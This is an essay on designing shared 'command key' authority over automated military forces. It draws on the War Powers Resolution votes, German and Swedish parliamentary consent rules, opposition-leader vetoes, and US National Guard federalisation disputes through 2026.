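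The arrangement covers covert action, which is any operation to influence events abroad in which the United States hides its role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), the president must approve each operation in a written finding and report it to both intelligence committees as soon as possible. In an emergency, he has 48 hours to put the finding in writing. If he decides that extraordinary circumstances require it, he can tell only the eight congressional leaders. After 180 days, he must show the finding to the full committees or explain why he will not.

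None of the eight legislators can stop the operation. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* state that the committees' approval is not a "condition precedent" to starting an intelligence activity. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, learned of a secret programme that intercepted communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it without legal or technical experts to consult, but the programme continued. If his approval had been required, he could have withheld it until he got the experts.

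Even this duty to inform would not cover most operations by automated forces. The covert-action rules exempt traditional military activities, and the Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon does not typically tell Congress beforehand about sensitive activities that support a larger military operation.

The group's membership would still be a useful model. Each chamber supplies two members from its majority and two from its minority, so each main party always has four seats. If the eight members held one share each and an order needed five shares, no order could pass without support from both parties. O'Hanlon's committee of six would not guarantee this.

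### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Nixon's veto, to regain some control of wars that presidents start. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. If Congress has not authorised the fighting after sixty days, he must end it, though he can take up to thirty more days to withdraw. Congress can also order him to stop earlier through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and he does not sign. Members can bring these measures to a vote without their leaders' approval, according to The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?*

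The sixty-day limit works like an expiry date on a command-key approval, except that the president decides whether the time has run out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, which made 1 May the deadline. President Trump declared that a ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities, although attacks continued and American ships were still blockading Iranian ports. A group of Democratic senators replied that the sixty-day clock "does not have a pause button", according to CBS News' *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. If automated ships with a built-in sixty-day timer had enforced the blockade, they would have withdrawn on 1 May unless somebody had renewed their orders.

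Opponents of military action forced repeated votes on Venezuela and Iran. The table lists the main votes. A vote in favour is a vote to end or forbid the fighting.

| Date | Chamber and conflict | For–against | Members who crossed party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | Senate, Iran | 47–53 | 1 Republican for, 1 Democrat against |
| 6 November 2025 | Senate, Venezuela | 49–51 | 2 Republicans for |
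| 17 December 2025 | House, Venezuela | 211–213 | 3 Republicans for, 1 Democrat against |
| 8 January 2026 | Senate, Venezuela | 52–47 | 5 Republicans for |
| 14 January 2026 | Senate, Venezuela | 50–51 | 3 Republicans for |
| 22 January 2026 | House, Venezuela | 215–215 | 2 Republicans for |
| 4 March 2026 | Senate, Iran | 47–53 | 1 Republican for, 1 Democrat against |
| 19 May 2026 | Senate, Iran | 50–47 | 4 Republicans for, 1 Democrat against |
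| 3 June 2026 | House, Iran | 215–208 | 4 Republicans for |
| 23 June 2026 | Senate, Iran | 50–48 | 4 Republicans for, 1 Democrat against |
| 15 September 2026 | House, Iran | 220–204 | 7 Republicans for |
| 24 September 2026 | Senate, Iran | 49–50 | 4 Republicans for, 1 Democrat against |
| 19 November 2026 | Senate, Iran | 48–51 | 3 Republicans for, 1 Democrat against |

The vote of 8 January, five days after American troops captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, only moved the resolution forward. Trump attacked the five Republicans who had supported it, and within a week two of them changed sides. Vice President JD Vance then broke a tie to kill the resolution (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*). The tied vote was on whether the resolution still qualified for a guaranteed vote. Its opponents argued that it did not, because no American troops were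 fighting in Venezuela. A majority can therefore take away the minority's right to force a vote.

The House passed a war powers resolution on Iran on 3 June and the Senate passed it on 23 June, making it the first of its kind to pass both chambers. Its passage depended on the absence of two Republican senators, one of them in hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). With their votes, the result would have been a tie. The next day Trump berated Republican senators over lunch, two of them switched sides, and the Senate narrowly blocked a separate resolution. Trump ignored the one that had passed, as Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*.

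A president cannot dismiss a senator, but he can back a rival in the next primary election. That threat does not explain every vote. In June, a month after losing a primary to a candidate Trump had endorsed, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted to end the war. He voted the other way in September and November, although he had no primary left to fear. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, supported the September resolution but opposed the November one. He told CBS News that it was "just a statement from Congress", according to *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Many Republicans also simply agreed with the war.

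The June votes show how much it matters which legislators hold the share. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, opposed the resolution. If the war had needed his approval to continue, it probably would have continued, although most of the members voting in each chamber wanted it to end. It probably would have stopped if Congress had needed to pass a renewal. The outcome on 1 May is harder to guess. Two weeks before, the Senate had voted 52–47 against ending the war, but some of those 52 senators might not have voted to continue it. Tillis said then that after the deadline it would be time to "fish or cut bait", according to the Associated Press' *Senate Republicans again reject effort to halt Trump's Iran war* (2026).

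To override Trump's veto of a binding law, opponents would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats won 56 Senate seats in November 2026 and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*, so even after a landslide they are well short. Senator Tim Kaine, who has led the effort, is considering cutting off funding instead. Under a renewal rule enforced by the machines, the president would need a majority to continue, so his opponents could stop him without a two-thirds vote.

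### Consent before deployment in Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, for armed deployments. A 2005 law sets out the procedure for deployments abroad. The government must submit a request stating the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops, the expected cost and the duration. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request by simple majority but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw consent later. Machines could enforce the limits on area, numbers and duration, so a German mandate would translate fairly easily into a signed order.

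The government may act before the Bundestag votes if danger is imminent or if a public debate would endanger the people it means to rescue. It must then ask for consent without delay, and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. In February 2011 German military aircraft flew 132 people out of Libya, and the government never asked for consent. The Green parliamentary group sued. In 2015 the court agreed that this had been an armed deployment, but held that the government need not seek approval for an operation that was over before the Bundestag could consider it. That rule is sensible for a rescue, but applied to an automated force that can finish a much larger operation in a few hours, it would remove the vote when it mattered most.

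The opposition cannot block a deployment unless some of the government's supporters join it. In November 2001 German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder faced a revolt in his own coalition over sending troops to fight terrorism after the September 11 attacks. He tied the deployment to a vote of confidence and won with two votes more than he needed. The main opposition parties favoured the deployment but voted no because they would not express confidence in Schröder. Neither side voted purely on the merits of the operation, and the same is likely to happen wherever a government depends on a parliamentary majority to survive.

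A single opposition group can make the government justify itself. For minor deployments, the government may treat parliament as having consented if no one objects within a week, but any parliamentary group, or 5% of the members, can demand a vote. A group can also go to court, as the Greens did, though they waited four years for a ruling.

The German constitution gives a large opposition more power over the gravest decision, declaring a state of defence, because the declaration needs two-thirds of the votes cast. It means that an armed attack on the country is under way or imminent. If an attack has already begun and the authorities cannot decide at once, the constitution treats the declaration as made, so an opposition cannot use its veto to leave the country undefended.

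### A parliament small enough to survive

Sweden has planned for a war in which its parliament, the Riksdag, cannot meet. The Riksdag chooses fifty of its members, in proportion to the parties' strength, for a War Delegation chaired by the Speaker. In war, or when war threatens, this delegation can take over the Riksdag's powers. It has done so only in exercises. It does not command the armed forces, which remain under the government.

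Because the delegation mirrors the party makeup of the Riksdag, the opposition is no more able to win an ordinary vote there than in the full chamber. It has more influence over whether the delegation takes over from the Riksdag. When war threatens but has not begun, the change requires the agreement of the prime minister and six of the ten members of the Foreign Affairs Advisory Council, where the parties are also represented. If opposition parties hold five of those seats, they can block the change. Once the country is at war, the council can act without the prime minister, and if the council cannot meet, the government decides alone.

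Elections have stronger protection. If war threatens when an election is due, the Riksdag can postpone it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so, so an opposition with just over a quarter of the seats can block the postponement.

A command-key system could make the delegation a holder. An enemy would find it much harder to kill or cut off fifty people than one, and nobody would have to decide which party leader spoke for the opposition. But if the delegation used its share by simple majority, the government's supporters would usually control that share. If it needed two-thirds, or 34 of the fifty, any seventeen members could block its use. The delegation would also be slow, since fifty people cannot debate an order in the minutes before a missile lands.

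### Why give the opposition leader a share

The opposition leader has the strongest motive to stop a government from using troops to stay in power, because she is most likely to replace it. In South Korea, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed the fence to get in, and 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, with none against. Only eighteen of the 190 came from Yoon's party. Officials later testified that they had received orders to track down or detain leading politicians, including the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung.

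The vote succeeded partly because some soldiers and commanders held back. Machines with a valid order would have sealed the building before the lawmakers arrived. If the order had needed Lee's approval, the machines would never have left their bases. Arresting Lee would not have helped Yoon, who would have had a reason to threaten him instead. To counter such threats, designers could give each holder a second code that looks like an approval but signals to the machines that the holder is under duress.

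Forethought points out that Congress has more incentive to oversee the government when the president's opponents hold a majority there. An opposition leader with a share of command authority would have the same incentive, and she would not need to win a majority before acting on it.

### What an opposition share would cost

An opposition leader's motive to stop a coup can also be a motive to embarrass the government. In February 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, began blocking military promotions to protest against the Biden administration's policy on travel for abortions, though he had no quarrel with the officers themselves. The Senate normally approves such promotions in large batches by unanimous consent, so one senator's objection was enough to hold them up. He delayed more than four hundred officers' promotions, most of them for months, and gave up that December without getting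 the policy changed. An opposition leader with a veto over military operations would have a much stronger bargaining position. Jonas and McWhorter saw this danger in giving the Speaker a say in nuclear launches.

Giving legislators a key could also make leaks more likely, since more people would know each plan and an opposition leader might gain from a leak. After the Maduro raid, Trump said that he had not told Congress beforehand because it tends to leak. But the executive branch leaks too. In March 2025 Trump's national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a group chat in which the defence secretary gave the timing of air strikes on Yemen. Giving an opposition leader a secure device is a modest risk by comparison, and an acceptable one if she can consult a few cleared advisers, as Rockefeller could not.

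A share of command authority could also weaken the opposition. An opposition leader who has approved a war can hardly campaign against it, which leaves voters who oppose it with nobody to vote for. A president might therefore welcome the leader's approval for every risky operation. Even a briefing can make it harder for the opposition to criticise the government. In 2009, when Nancy Pelosi criticised the CIA's brutal interrogations of prisoners, Republicans answered that the agency had told her about them in 2002, and she spent weeks disputing what she had been told.

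In many countries it is unclear who the opposition's holder would be. Britain has an official leader of the opposition, and the Speaker of the House of Commons can name that person if there is any doubt. After the German election of February 2025, the largest opposition party was the far-right Alternative for Germany, which the other parties refuse to work with. A rule that gave the share to the largest opposition party would have given it to the one that the Greens and the Left, also in opposition, trust least. In the United States, if the law gave the share to the Senate minority leader, it would pass to a Republican in January 2027, when Democrats take control, and Trump would gain a friendly holder. A better rule would name the senior congressional leader of the largest party other than the president's.

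The democratic objection, that a veto lets the party voters rejected stop the party they chose to govern, is harder to answer. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an opposition leader could not block an order alone, but the other holders could also act without her, including in a coup. Any share strong enough to stop a president who wants to cling to power could also be used to stop an elected president from doing his job.

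### A share for use at home only

These drawbacks mainly affect foreign operations, while the motive that makes an opposition leader valuable concerns domestic ones. A country could therefore require her approval only when armed machines operate on its own territory. It could exempt unarmed work, such as flood relief, and the interception of incoming missiles and aircraft. Three American episodes give a rough test.

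In December 2020, after Trump had lost the election, someone drafted an order for him telling the defence secretary to seize voting machines. Trump never signed it. If he had, a Democratic leader with a share of command authority would have refused to approve it, so automated forces would not have carried it out. On 6 January 2021, the Democratic leaders of Congress had just fled the Capitol and were telephoning for troops, so they would have approved a deployment within seconds.

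In the third case, by contrast, an opposition leader's veto could have done harm. In September 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a federal court's order admitting nine Black pupils to a white school. The senior Democrat in the Senate was Lyndon Johnson of Texas, and many of his southern colleagues were furious about the deployment. If it had required Johnson's approval, he might well have refused, leaving the pupils without protection. Congress could reduce this danger by accepting a judge's finding that people are resisting a court order in place of the opposition leader's approval. A president who wanted to misuse the exception would still have to persuade the judge.

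Elections might justify a stricter rule. From ninety days before a national election until the winners take office, the rule could require the opposition leader's approval even when the judge's finding would normally replace it. Armed machines have little legitimate work at polling places, since federal law already makes it a crime to station troops there unless they are needed to repel armed enemies. The risk is that if the opposition's supporters rioted after losing, their leader might refuse to let machines protect the parliament. The government could still respond with police officers and human soldiers, but if automation eventually replaced them too, the stricter rule would become dangerous.

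Foreign operations should stay outside this rule even during elections. Iran was a central issue in the 2026 midterm campaign. If operations abroad had also needed a Democratic leader's approval from early August, she could have ended the war just before the vote or taken part of the blame for continuing it. Either way, both parties would have treated the decision as part of the campaign. A foreign enemy could also time an attack on an ally for the weeks before an election.

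### The American constitutional obstacle

Between 1983 and 1991 the Supreme Court struck down three laws that gave Congress or its agents a role in carrying out the law. The first case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), concerned Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The attorney general let him stay, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such decisions, and the House cancelled this one. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

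In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court considered a law that gave the comptroller general, the head of Congress's auditing agency, the power to determine cuts in federal spending. Because Congress could remove him from office, the Court ruled that he could not carry out the law.

The third case most closely resembles a command key. Congress had agreed to transfer the two federal airports near Washington to a regional authority, on condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto the authority's main decisions. In 1991 the Court rejected the board. It reasoned that members of Congress could not exercise the veto if it was executive power, and had to pass a bill if it was legislative power. A majority leader who had to approve a military operation would face the same dilemma. The Constitution also forbids members of Congress from holding any other federal office.

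Because of *Chadha*, most lawyers doubt that a concurrent resolution can end a war. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, argues that the June 2026 resolution bound Trump anyway, because Congress created this procedure to enforce its own power over war. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson 2026) argues that such resolutions may have legal effects even if they lack the force of law. One reason is the Supreme Court's usual test for disputes between the branches, which Mulligan explains. Under that test, a president's authority is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, and he must show that the power in question is his alone.

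Supporters of giving legislators a share of command authority argue that Congress creates and pays for the armed forces. Mulligan reports the argument that a legislature that may choose to have no army must also have the "lesser authority" to define how a president may use the army it provides. Congress has also used its control of funding several times to end or prevent military operations.

This is a good argument for conditions in general, but the airports case weakens it as an argument for giving a legislator a share. Congress was also free to keep what it was giving away in that case, yet the Court struck down the condition because members of Congress held the veto. Mulligan adds that Congress cannot use spending conditions to take over powers that belong only to another branch, and that many scholars think Congress would go too far if it gave orders directly to military officers. A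 senator whose signature the machines require would come uncomfortably close to doing that. Supporters could reply that she can only withhold approval, not give orders on her own, but the airports board also had only a veto.

Giving the share to an official whom the opposition recommends would not solve the problem. If he belonged to the executive branch, the president could probably dismiss him under *Slaughter*. If Congress could dismiss him, then under *Bowsher* he could not carry out the law.

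Informal arrangements sometimes survive where formal ones fail. After *Chadha*, congressional committees still expected agencies to get their approval before moving money between programmes, and the agencies usually complied because they would need the committees' goodwill the following year. But in March 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion towards Trump's border wall without the customary approvals. A president who no longer cared about goodwill could ignore an informal command arrangement just as easily, unless the machines enforced it.

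Short of a constitutional amendment, the safest course is to have the machines enforce a law instead of a legislator's decision. Congress could buy only machines that stop after sixty days unless a new statute authorises the operation, or that wait a fixed time before a domestic deployment so that Congress can meet. Somebody would have to certify to the machines that the statute had passed. The Archivist of the United States receives new laws, but the president can dismiss the Archivist, as Trump did in February 2025. A judge would be safer, and would only have to read the statute.

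## State governors and the National Guard

Each US state elects its own governor, whom the president cannot dismiss. Governors, unlike judges and legislators, also command troops. Each state has a National Guard, a mostly part-time force that responds to floods and riots at home and can fight abroad as part of the federal armed forces. Each governor therefore controls part of the force instead of approving orders to the whole, but federal law often lets the president take control of that part.

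### Who commands the Guard

Guard members serve in one of three legal conditions. Two of them take their names from parts of the U.S. Code.

| Condition | Who commands | Who pays | Can the troops enforce the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | Yes, within state law |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | Yes, within state law |
| Title 10 | President | Federal government | Only if the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it |

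The restriction on Title 10 troops comes from the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which keeps federal soldiers out of ordinary policing. This gives a president a reason to seek a governor's cooperation, because Guard members can police a city at federal expense while the governor commands them but usually cannot once the president does.

Moving troops from a governor's command to the president's is called federalisation. Washington, D.C., has no governor, so the president always commands its Guard.

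### One officer in two chains of command

In a large disaster, federal troops and a state's Guard often work in the same area under separate commanders. Since 2004, a single officer, called a dual-status commander, has been able to lead both. The defence secretary must authorise the appointment and the governor must consent to it, according to GAO's *Homeland Defense* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors. A law passed in 2011 made a dual-status commander the usual arrangement when both forces help civilian authorities.

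The National Governors Association's *Memorandum of Agreement*, a model contract between a state and the Pentagon, sets out how one officer can command both state and federal troops. The governor and the defence secretary each sign a letter naming the officer, the operation, the area and the duration. The officer takes orders from both governments but may never pass a federal order to state troops or a state order to federal ones. An officer who thinks an order may be illegal must consult military lawyers from both sides before acting on it. If the two governments have conflicting aims, the officer tells both and meanwhile continues each government's mission with that government's own troops. If they still cannot agree, either can end the appointment.

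The president and the governor must both approve the creation of a post in which one officer serves both governments. After that, the president can order federal troops, and the governor can order the Guard, without the other's approval.

By 2013 the Pentagon had authorised dual-status commanders for about two dozen events, mostly planned ones such as party conventions and summits. Hurricane Sandy, in October 2012, was the first disaster in which one led both state and federal troops. Six states received authorisation, but only New York and New Jersey used it. Many federal units arrived in the New York area within days, and officials involved later disagreed about how well the arrangement had worked. GAO had warned in October 2012 that the Pentagon had no guidance for disasters affecting several states. The Cipher Brief's *Harvey Tests Post-Katrina Military Response Reforms* describes how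 Texas used a dual-status commander for Hurricane Harvey in 2017, at its governor's request.

In all these cases the governor and the president wanted much the same thing. The cases show that one officer can coordinate two forces, but not what happens when the two governments are in serious conflict.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. President George W. Bush offered Governor Kathleen Blanco a dual-status commander, Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, who already led the federal troops. *A Failure of Initiative*, a House select committee report, says that Honoré would have answered to Blanco for the Louisiana Guard and to Bush for the federal troops. Blanco refused on 3 September. She wanted federal troops but also wanted to keep command of the Guard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wider Powers for U.S. Forces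 in Disasters Are Under Review*.

The governor would formally have kept command of the Guard. But her commander would have been a career federal officer who also answered to the president, so she had some reason to doubt that her wishes would come first.

After Hurricane Katrina, the National Guard and active-duty troops stayed under separate commanders. DVIDS's *Sandy Response Reaffirms Value of Dual-status Commanders*, a military news account, says this led to duplicated work. The House report's daily figures suggest that the argument over command may also have caused delay. The number of active-duty troops in Louisiana and its neighbours rose from 4,631 on 3 September to 10,952 the next day, after Bush stopped waiting for an agreement. Facing South's *Bush politicking delayed Nat'l Guard for a WEEK after Katrina* (2005), a hostile account, says that he settled for an arrangement Louisiana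 had accepted four days earlier.

The two sides disagree about who caused the delay. An unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times that the White House had proposed a single chain of command two days after the storm. Blanco's version, given in a correction to another article (Los Angeles Times, 2005), is that she made the telephone calls that day and Bush did not press her to accept federal control. The House report also attributes the delay to a slow system for requesting federal troops, and more than 22,000 Guard members were already in the region when Blanco refused.

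Paul McHale, the Pentagon official who had recommended the joint commander, later decided that it would have been a mistake. He told senators that such a command "falls apart if you have a difference of opinion between two executives", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon backs dual leaders in domestic crises* (2006). He still favoured one commander for events with time to plan. His objection also applies to automated forces, because a machine under two commanders needs a rule for what to do when their orders conflict.

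### What federal law can take away

In 1957, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used his state's National Guard to keep nine Black pupils out of a school in Little Rock. When a federal judge ordered him to stop, he withdrew the troops and left the pupils to face a mob. President Eisenhower then sent paratroopers and federalised the whole Arkansas Guard, about ten thousand people. Faubus lost command of the entire force in a day, and the Guard began protecting the pupils under Eisenhower's orders.

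Eisenhower acted under the Insurrection Act, a group of laws dating from 1792 to 1871 that lets a president use federal troops or the Guard inside the country. It covers three situations:

- A state's legislature or governor asks for help against an insurrection.
- Resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- Violence deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state cannot or will not protect them, or the violence obstructs federal law.

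The Insurrection Act requires a state's agreement only when the president sends troops to suppress an insurrection against that state's government. Lyndon Johnson used the act in 1965 to protect civil rights marchers in Alabama without a request from its governor. In 1992 George H. W. Bush used it during riots in Los Angeles after California's governor asked him to.

The Insurrection Act has few safeguards against a president who misuses it. He must order the rioters to disperse before using troops, but he does not need Congress's approval. The Supreme Court held in 1827 that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, the Guard's predecessor, and judges remain reluctant to second-guess military decisions. After Katrina, Congress widened the act to cover natural disasters. The governors had no legal power to block the change, but all fifty objected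 and lobbied Congress, which repealed it in January 2008.

A 1952 law required governors' consent before the federal government could order Guard members to active duty for training. In the 1980s several governors refused to send troops to exercises in Central America because they opposed American policy there. Congress responded in 1986 with the Montgomery Amendment, which barred governors from withholding consent to training abroad because of its location, purpose, type or schedule.

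Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, sued. A three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit ruled for him in 1988, but the full court reheard the case, *Perpich v. United States Department of Defense*, and upheld the amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the full court in 1990. It reasoned that since 1933 everyone who joins a state's Guard has also joined a federal reserve force. Members called to federal duty leave the state's militia until that duty ends, so the states' constitutional authority to train their militias does not limit Congress's power to raise armies. The Court also noted that governors could still object if they needed the troops for an emergency at home.

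Governors lost in *Perpich*, but the decision gives some support to command keys. Congress had given state officials a veto over federal military training, and the Court treated that veto as something Congress could grant or withdraw. Congress might therefore be able to require a governor's consent before automated forces operate in that governor's state. A president could answer that training matters much less than an operation. The president could also cite *Printz* (1997), in which the Court objected to a law that had state officers carry out a federal programme without effective presidential control. A governor's veto would at least avoid the problem in *Bowsher*, because Congress cannot remove a governor.

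### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

In 2025 President Trump federalised Guard troops in three states whose governors objected. He relied on section 12406 of Title 10 rather than the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 allows a call-up in case of invasion, rebellion or the danger of rebellion, or when the president cannot enforce federal law with the "regular forces".

Trump first called up the Guard in June in California, where protesters were opposing immigration raids in Los Angeles. He eventually deployed about 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines. Five days after the call-up, Judge Charles Breyer ordered Trump to return the Guard to Governor Gavin Newsom, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended that order within hours. It later ruled that judges must accept a president's decision if there is even a "colorable" basis for it. The government urged the Supreme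 Court to follow this test in its brief in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). Section 12406 also requires orders to go "through the governors", but the Ninth Circuit held that this gave Newsom no veto. In September, after most of the troops had left, Breyer found that the administration had illegally used soldiers to enforce the law.

In late September Trump called up 200 Oregon Guard members for Portland, where there had been protests outside an immigration office. Judge Karin Immergut, whom he had appointed, blocked the order on 4 October. He then tried to send California's Guard, and on 5 October she barred him from using any state's Guard in Portland. She made her ruling permanent in November after a trial.

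Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard on 4 October and brought in Texas troops the next day. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas supported this, while Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois opposed it. Judge April Perry blocked the deployment on 9 October. A week later the appeals court let the troops stay under federal control but did not let Trump deploy them, so for a time neither he nor Pritzker could use the Illinois troops.

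On 23 December the justices refused to lift the block, by a vote of 6–3 according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). The unsigned opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government said the phrase meant civilian officers such as immigration agents, so Trump could call the Guard when those agents could not cope. The Court thought it probably meant the regular military. On that reading, a president can call the Guard only if he is unable to execute the laws even with the army, and that condition can apply only where the army could lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the army from doing so, and the government had not named any law that allowed it in Illinois.

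The government relied instead on the president's inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings. But it had said that such protection does not count as "executing the laws" under the Posse Comitatus Act. The Court found it hard to see how the same protection could count as executing the laws under section 12406.

Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the Court had revived an argument Illinois gave up when it accepted the government's meaning of "regular forces" in the lower courts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority on narrower grounds. He worried that a president might now be unable to call up the Guard to protect a courthouse from a mob when the army was too far away. He also pointed out that the ruling did not affect the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular troops. A president might therefore use the army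 more and the Guard less.

Illinois won because the Court read a statute narrowly, and the opinion does not give governors a right to refuse. Congress could change the statute, and the Court called its conclusions preliminary. The governors' independence still mattered, because an official whom the president could dismiss would have been much less likely to sue him.

SCOTUSblog noted that the order also weakened the government's appeal in the Portland case. On New Year's Eve, Trump said he was ending his efforts to put the Guard in the three cities but added that "we will come back" (Rose, 2026, *Fatal ICE shooting could result in another messy battle for control*).

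A week later an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Governor Tim Walz prepared the Minnesota Guard to keep the peace and indicated that it would not confront federal agents. The Pentagon put 1,500 federal soldiers on alert for possible deployment there, and Walz mobilised his Guard, according to Business Standard's *Pentagon puts 1,500 troops on alert for possible Minnesota deployment*. The Justice Department had also opened a criminal investigation of Walz. Although a president cannot dismiss a governor, he can threaten one with prosecution or a federal deployment.

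### Governors who sent their troops

Trump had more success where governors agreed with him. After he deployed the Guard in Washington in August 2025, more than a dozen Republican-led states sent members to help. By June 2026 the city had over 4,800 Guard troops, nearly twice as many as a month before, according to NPR's *In a first since Trump deployed the guard to D.C* (2026). A federal judge had ruled the deployment unlawful in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue during the appeal. In November 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth approved sending another 60 vehicles, according to Parks's *Hegseth expands National Guard patrols in DC with military vehicles and boats* (2026).

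Willing governors can also use troops in their own states. Louisiana's Guard patrolled New Orleans with up to 350 troops for eight months, until the deployment ended in August 2026 (Slayton, 2026, *National Guard ends eight-month deployment to New Orleans*). The administration has explored going further and using Guard troops as immigration officers, under a legal theory that no court has tested (Tubman, 2026, *DHS memo shows Trump administration explored using National Guard in immigration enforcement*).

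Four Democratic governors sent troops to Washington in June 2026 for the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. Their offices said the troops were there to help with crowds, but the federal task force counted them among its own. Kentucky sent one soldier, and Governor Andy Beshear's office told NPR that the federal government had diverted the soldier to the task force without the governor's knowledge or consent. An automated unit would have been harder to divert if it accepted only orders that Beshear had signed for a named mission.

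A governor who lends troops can also recall them. In November 2026 Democrats won the governorships of six states that together had 662 troops in Washington, 514 of them from Georgia. Dempsey and Jaime (2026), in *Newly elected Democratic governors could bring troops home*, say the new governors can bring them back, although the Pentagon has authorised the mission until January 2029. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has criticised the mission but has not announced a recall.

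Governors' power to withhold National Guard troops limits a president less than it may seem. Each governor acts independently of the president but can withhold only one state's troops, so a president who needs 5,000 can ask friendly governors and ignore the rest.

### Dividing the force or dividing the authority

An automated military could follow the Guard's example and give each commander sole control of some of the machines, or it could keep a single force and require several officeholders to approve its orders. Both arrangements prevent one person from controlling everything, but they fail in different ways.

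Suppose each of five people independently has a one-in-ten chance of trying to misuse the force. The table compares a single commander, five commanders who each control a fifth of the machines, and five people who share authority over all the machines under a 3-of-5 rule.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone misuses at least a fifth of the machines | At least three-fifths | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
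| One commander | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five commanders | 41% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| Five holders, 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.86% |

Dividing the force among five commanders makes misuse of at least part of it four times as likely as under a single commander, but makes a total takeover almost impossible. If five officeholders instead share authority over the whole force, any misuse is rare, but three corrupt ones would control every machine, and the two honest ones would have nothing to resist with. With a divided force, three corrupt commanders would still face the two-fifths held by the other two.

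Whether it is safer to divide the force among governors or leave it with one commander depends on how much of it a coup needs. A few battalions have been enough when other units stood aside. If one of five commanders could seize the capital with a fifth of the machines before anyone reacted, dividing the force would be worse than leaving it with one commander. If the other four would fight back, the plotter would probably lose, but only after a battle. This comparison also assumes too much independence, since governors of the same party may act together.

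Dividing military forces between the states and the federal government gave both sides troops to fight with at the start of the Civil War. In January 1861 Georgia's governor, Joseph Brown, sent state militia to seize a federal fort near Savannah, more than two weeks before Georgia left the Union. Other southern states also seized forts and arsenals. When Lincoln called for 75,000 militia that April, several governors refused to supply any, and some of their states joined the rebellion. But northern governors sent their militia quickly, at a time when the regular army had only about 16,000 soldiers.

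Human troops on opposite sides may hesitate to fire on people from their own country, and officers can telephone each other to keep units apart. Machines under rival governments would hesitate only if someone had programmed them to. An alert like Minnesota's would be much more dangerous if both governments had automated forces and each feared the other would strike first.

For most purposes, a single force with shared authority is safer than fifty state forces, provided that it is hard to corrupt enough of the people who share that authority. The force's machines could still need the approval of a state's governor, as well as the usual approvals, before operating in that state. A president could not then get around Governor Pritzker of Illinois by asking Governor Abbott of Texas. Governors would have no say over operations abroad, where requiring their consent would add fifty possible vetoes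 but little protection against a coup.

A governor's refusal should not always be final, since Faubus would have refused to let Eisenhower use automated forces to protect the pupils. A judge could override the refusal by finding that people are resisting a court order, the same exception suggested for an opposition leader's veto.

If states kept their own automated forces, federalising them would mean changing the list of keyholders. If the president could do that alone, he would control every state's machines within seconds, whereas Judges Breyer and Perry each took five days to rule against him. If the governor had to agree, a governor like Faubus could keep using his machines against pupils. A compromise would be to let the president ground a state's machines immediately, but use them only with the approval of the governor or a judge. The appeals court's order in Illinois had a similar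 effect. The same rule would have to cover the president's own machines in that state, or he could ground the governor's force and send in his own.

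## When one party holds several branches

Only Republican governors sent troops to Washington for President Trump in 2025, and only Democratic governors sued him over the National Guard. He could not dismiss any of them, so fear of dismissal does not explain the difference. Key holders whom the president cannot dismiss may still do what he wants because they belong to his party.

### Branch loyalty and party loyalty

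In *Federalist 51* (1788), a defense of the American constitution, James Madison argued that each branch needs the legal means to resist the others, and that the people who run it need personal reasons to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. By this reasoning, a senator who enjoys the Senate's power will defend it against a president who tries to take it, even if he cares little for the constitution. Madison also wanted officials to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, because a judge whose salary the legislature controls is independent only in name.

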